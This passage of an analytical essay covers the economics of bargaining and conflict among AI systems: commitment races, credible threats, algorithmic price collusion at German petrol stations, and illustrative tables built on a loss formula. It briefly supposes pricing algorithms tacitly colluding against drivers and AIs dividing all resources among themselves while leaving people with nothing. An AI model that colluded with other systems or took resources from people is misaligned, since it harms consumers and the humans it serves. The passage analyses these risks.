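Some deals are also available only for a limited time. Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* compares them to insurance, which nobody will sell for a house that has already burned down. Two developers with equal chances of winning a prize of 100 might both prefer a guaranteed 50, but once one has won, it has no reason to share.

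### Threats and hasty commitments

Technology that makes promises believable can also make threats believable. Hammond and colleagues give the example of criminals who lock a victim's files and demand a ransom. Victims are more likely to pay if software guarantees that they will get the files back.

An AI may also gain by committing to a demand before its rival does. Suppose two AIs are dividing a prize of 100, and one binds itself to fight unless it gets 70. If fighting would leave the other with less than 30, the other does best to accept 30. Each therefore wants to commit first, even without knowing whether the other already has. If both commit to demanding 70, they will fight, although either would have accepted an even split.

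During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system to ensure nuclear retaliation even if its leaders were dead. Such a system deters an enemy better if nobody can stop it, but that also makes a false alarm more dangerous. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* warns that if nobody prevents threats, the future could lose much of its value or become worse than nothing.

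### Agreements at other people's expense

When AIs do agree, outsiders may be worse off. German petrol stations began to adopt pricing algorithms widely in 2017. Hammond and colleagues cite a study that found the algorithms raised profit margins by 28 per cent in markets with two competing stations, which suggests that they had learned to avoid price competition.

Suppose the margin was 10 cents a litre, so it rises to 12.8 cents, and drivers who bought 100 million litres now buy 1 per cent less. They pay about €2.8 million more for the fuel they still buy, which is a transfer to the stations. The lost sales destroy only about €0.1 million of surplus. But higher margins may attract new petrol stations, just as high commissions attract estate agents, and the cost of building them could turn much of the transfer into waste.

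AIs could also peacefully divide all resources among themselves and leave people with nothing, a transfer that the loss identity would not count.

### Three possible worlds

The loss identity, s(d − b) + h, shows how much these differences could matter. In the first world below, property is secure and rivals use few resources to settle most disputes. In the second, property is still secure, but many contracts, licences and other privileges go to whoever competes hardest, and almost anyone can compete for them. In the third, a few armed powers can seize most of what the others own. All the inputs are assumptions chosen to fit these descriptions, so the results are illustrations, not forecasts.

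| | Secure property, cheap bargaining | Open contests, cheap entry | Conflict, attack has the advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed contested share, s | 5% | 30% | 70% |
| Assumed dissipation ratio, d | 20% | 90% | 70% |
| Assumed by-product, b | 10% | 20% | 5% |
| Assumed outside harm, h | 1% | 2% | 20% |
| Net loss as a share of all value | 1.5% | 23% | 65.5% |

Rivals spend a smaller share of each prize in the third world than in the second, because there are fewer of them. The loss is still almost three times as large, mainly because they are competing for much more.

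The next table starts from the second world and changes one assumption at a time, using the lowest and highest values from the three worlds.

| Assumption changed | Range of values | Range of net loss |
|---|---|---|
| Contested share, s | 5–70% | 5.5–51% |
| Dissipation ratio, d | 20–90% | 2–23% |
| By-product, b | 5–20% | 23–27.5% |
| Outside harm, h | 1–20% | 22–41% |

The contested share affects the likely loss most, partly because its assumed range is so wide. Today's military spending is consistent with about 5 per cent of output being open to seizure. For that share to rise to 70 per cent, the laws and defences that now protect property would have to break down. We would therefore learn more about the likely loss from evidence on whether AI is weakening those protections than from a better estimate of how much AIs bid.

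Varying the by-product, b, over the range in the table has little effect on the loss, but b could be far larger if most of the contests were races to invent useful things. If b were 150 per cent in the second world, the loss of 23 per cent would become a gain of 16 per cent.
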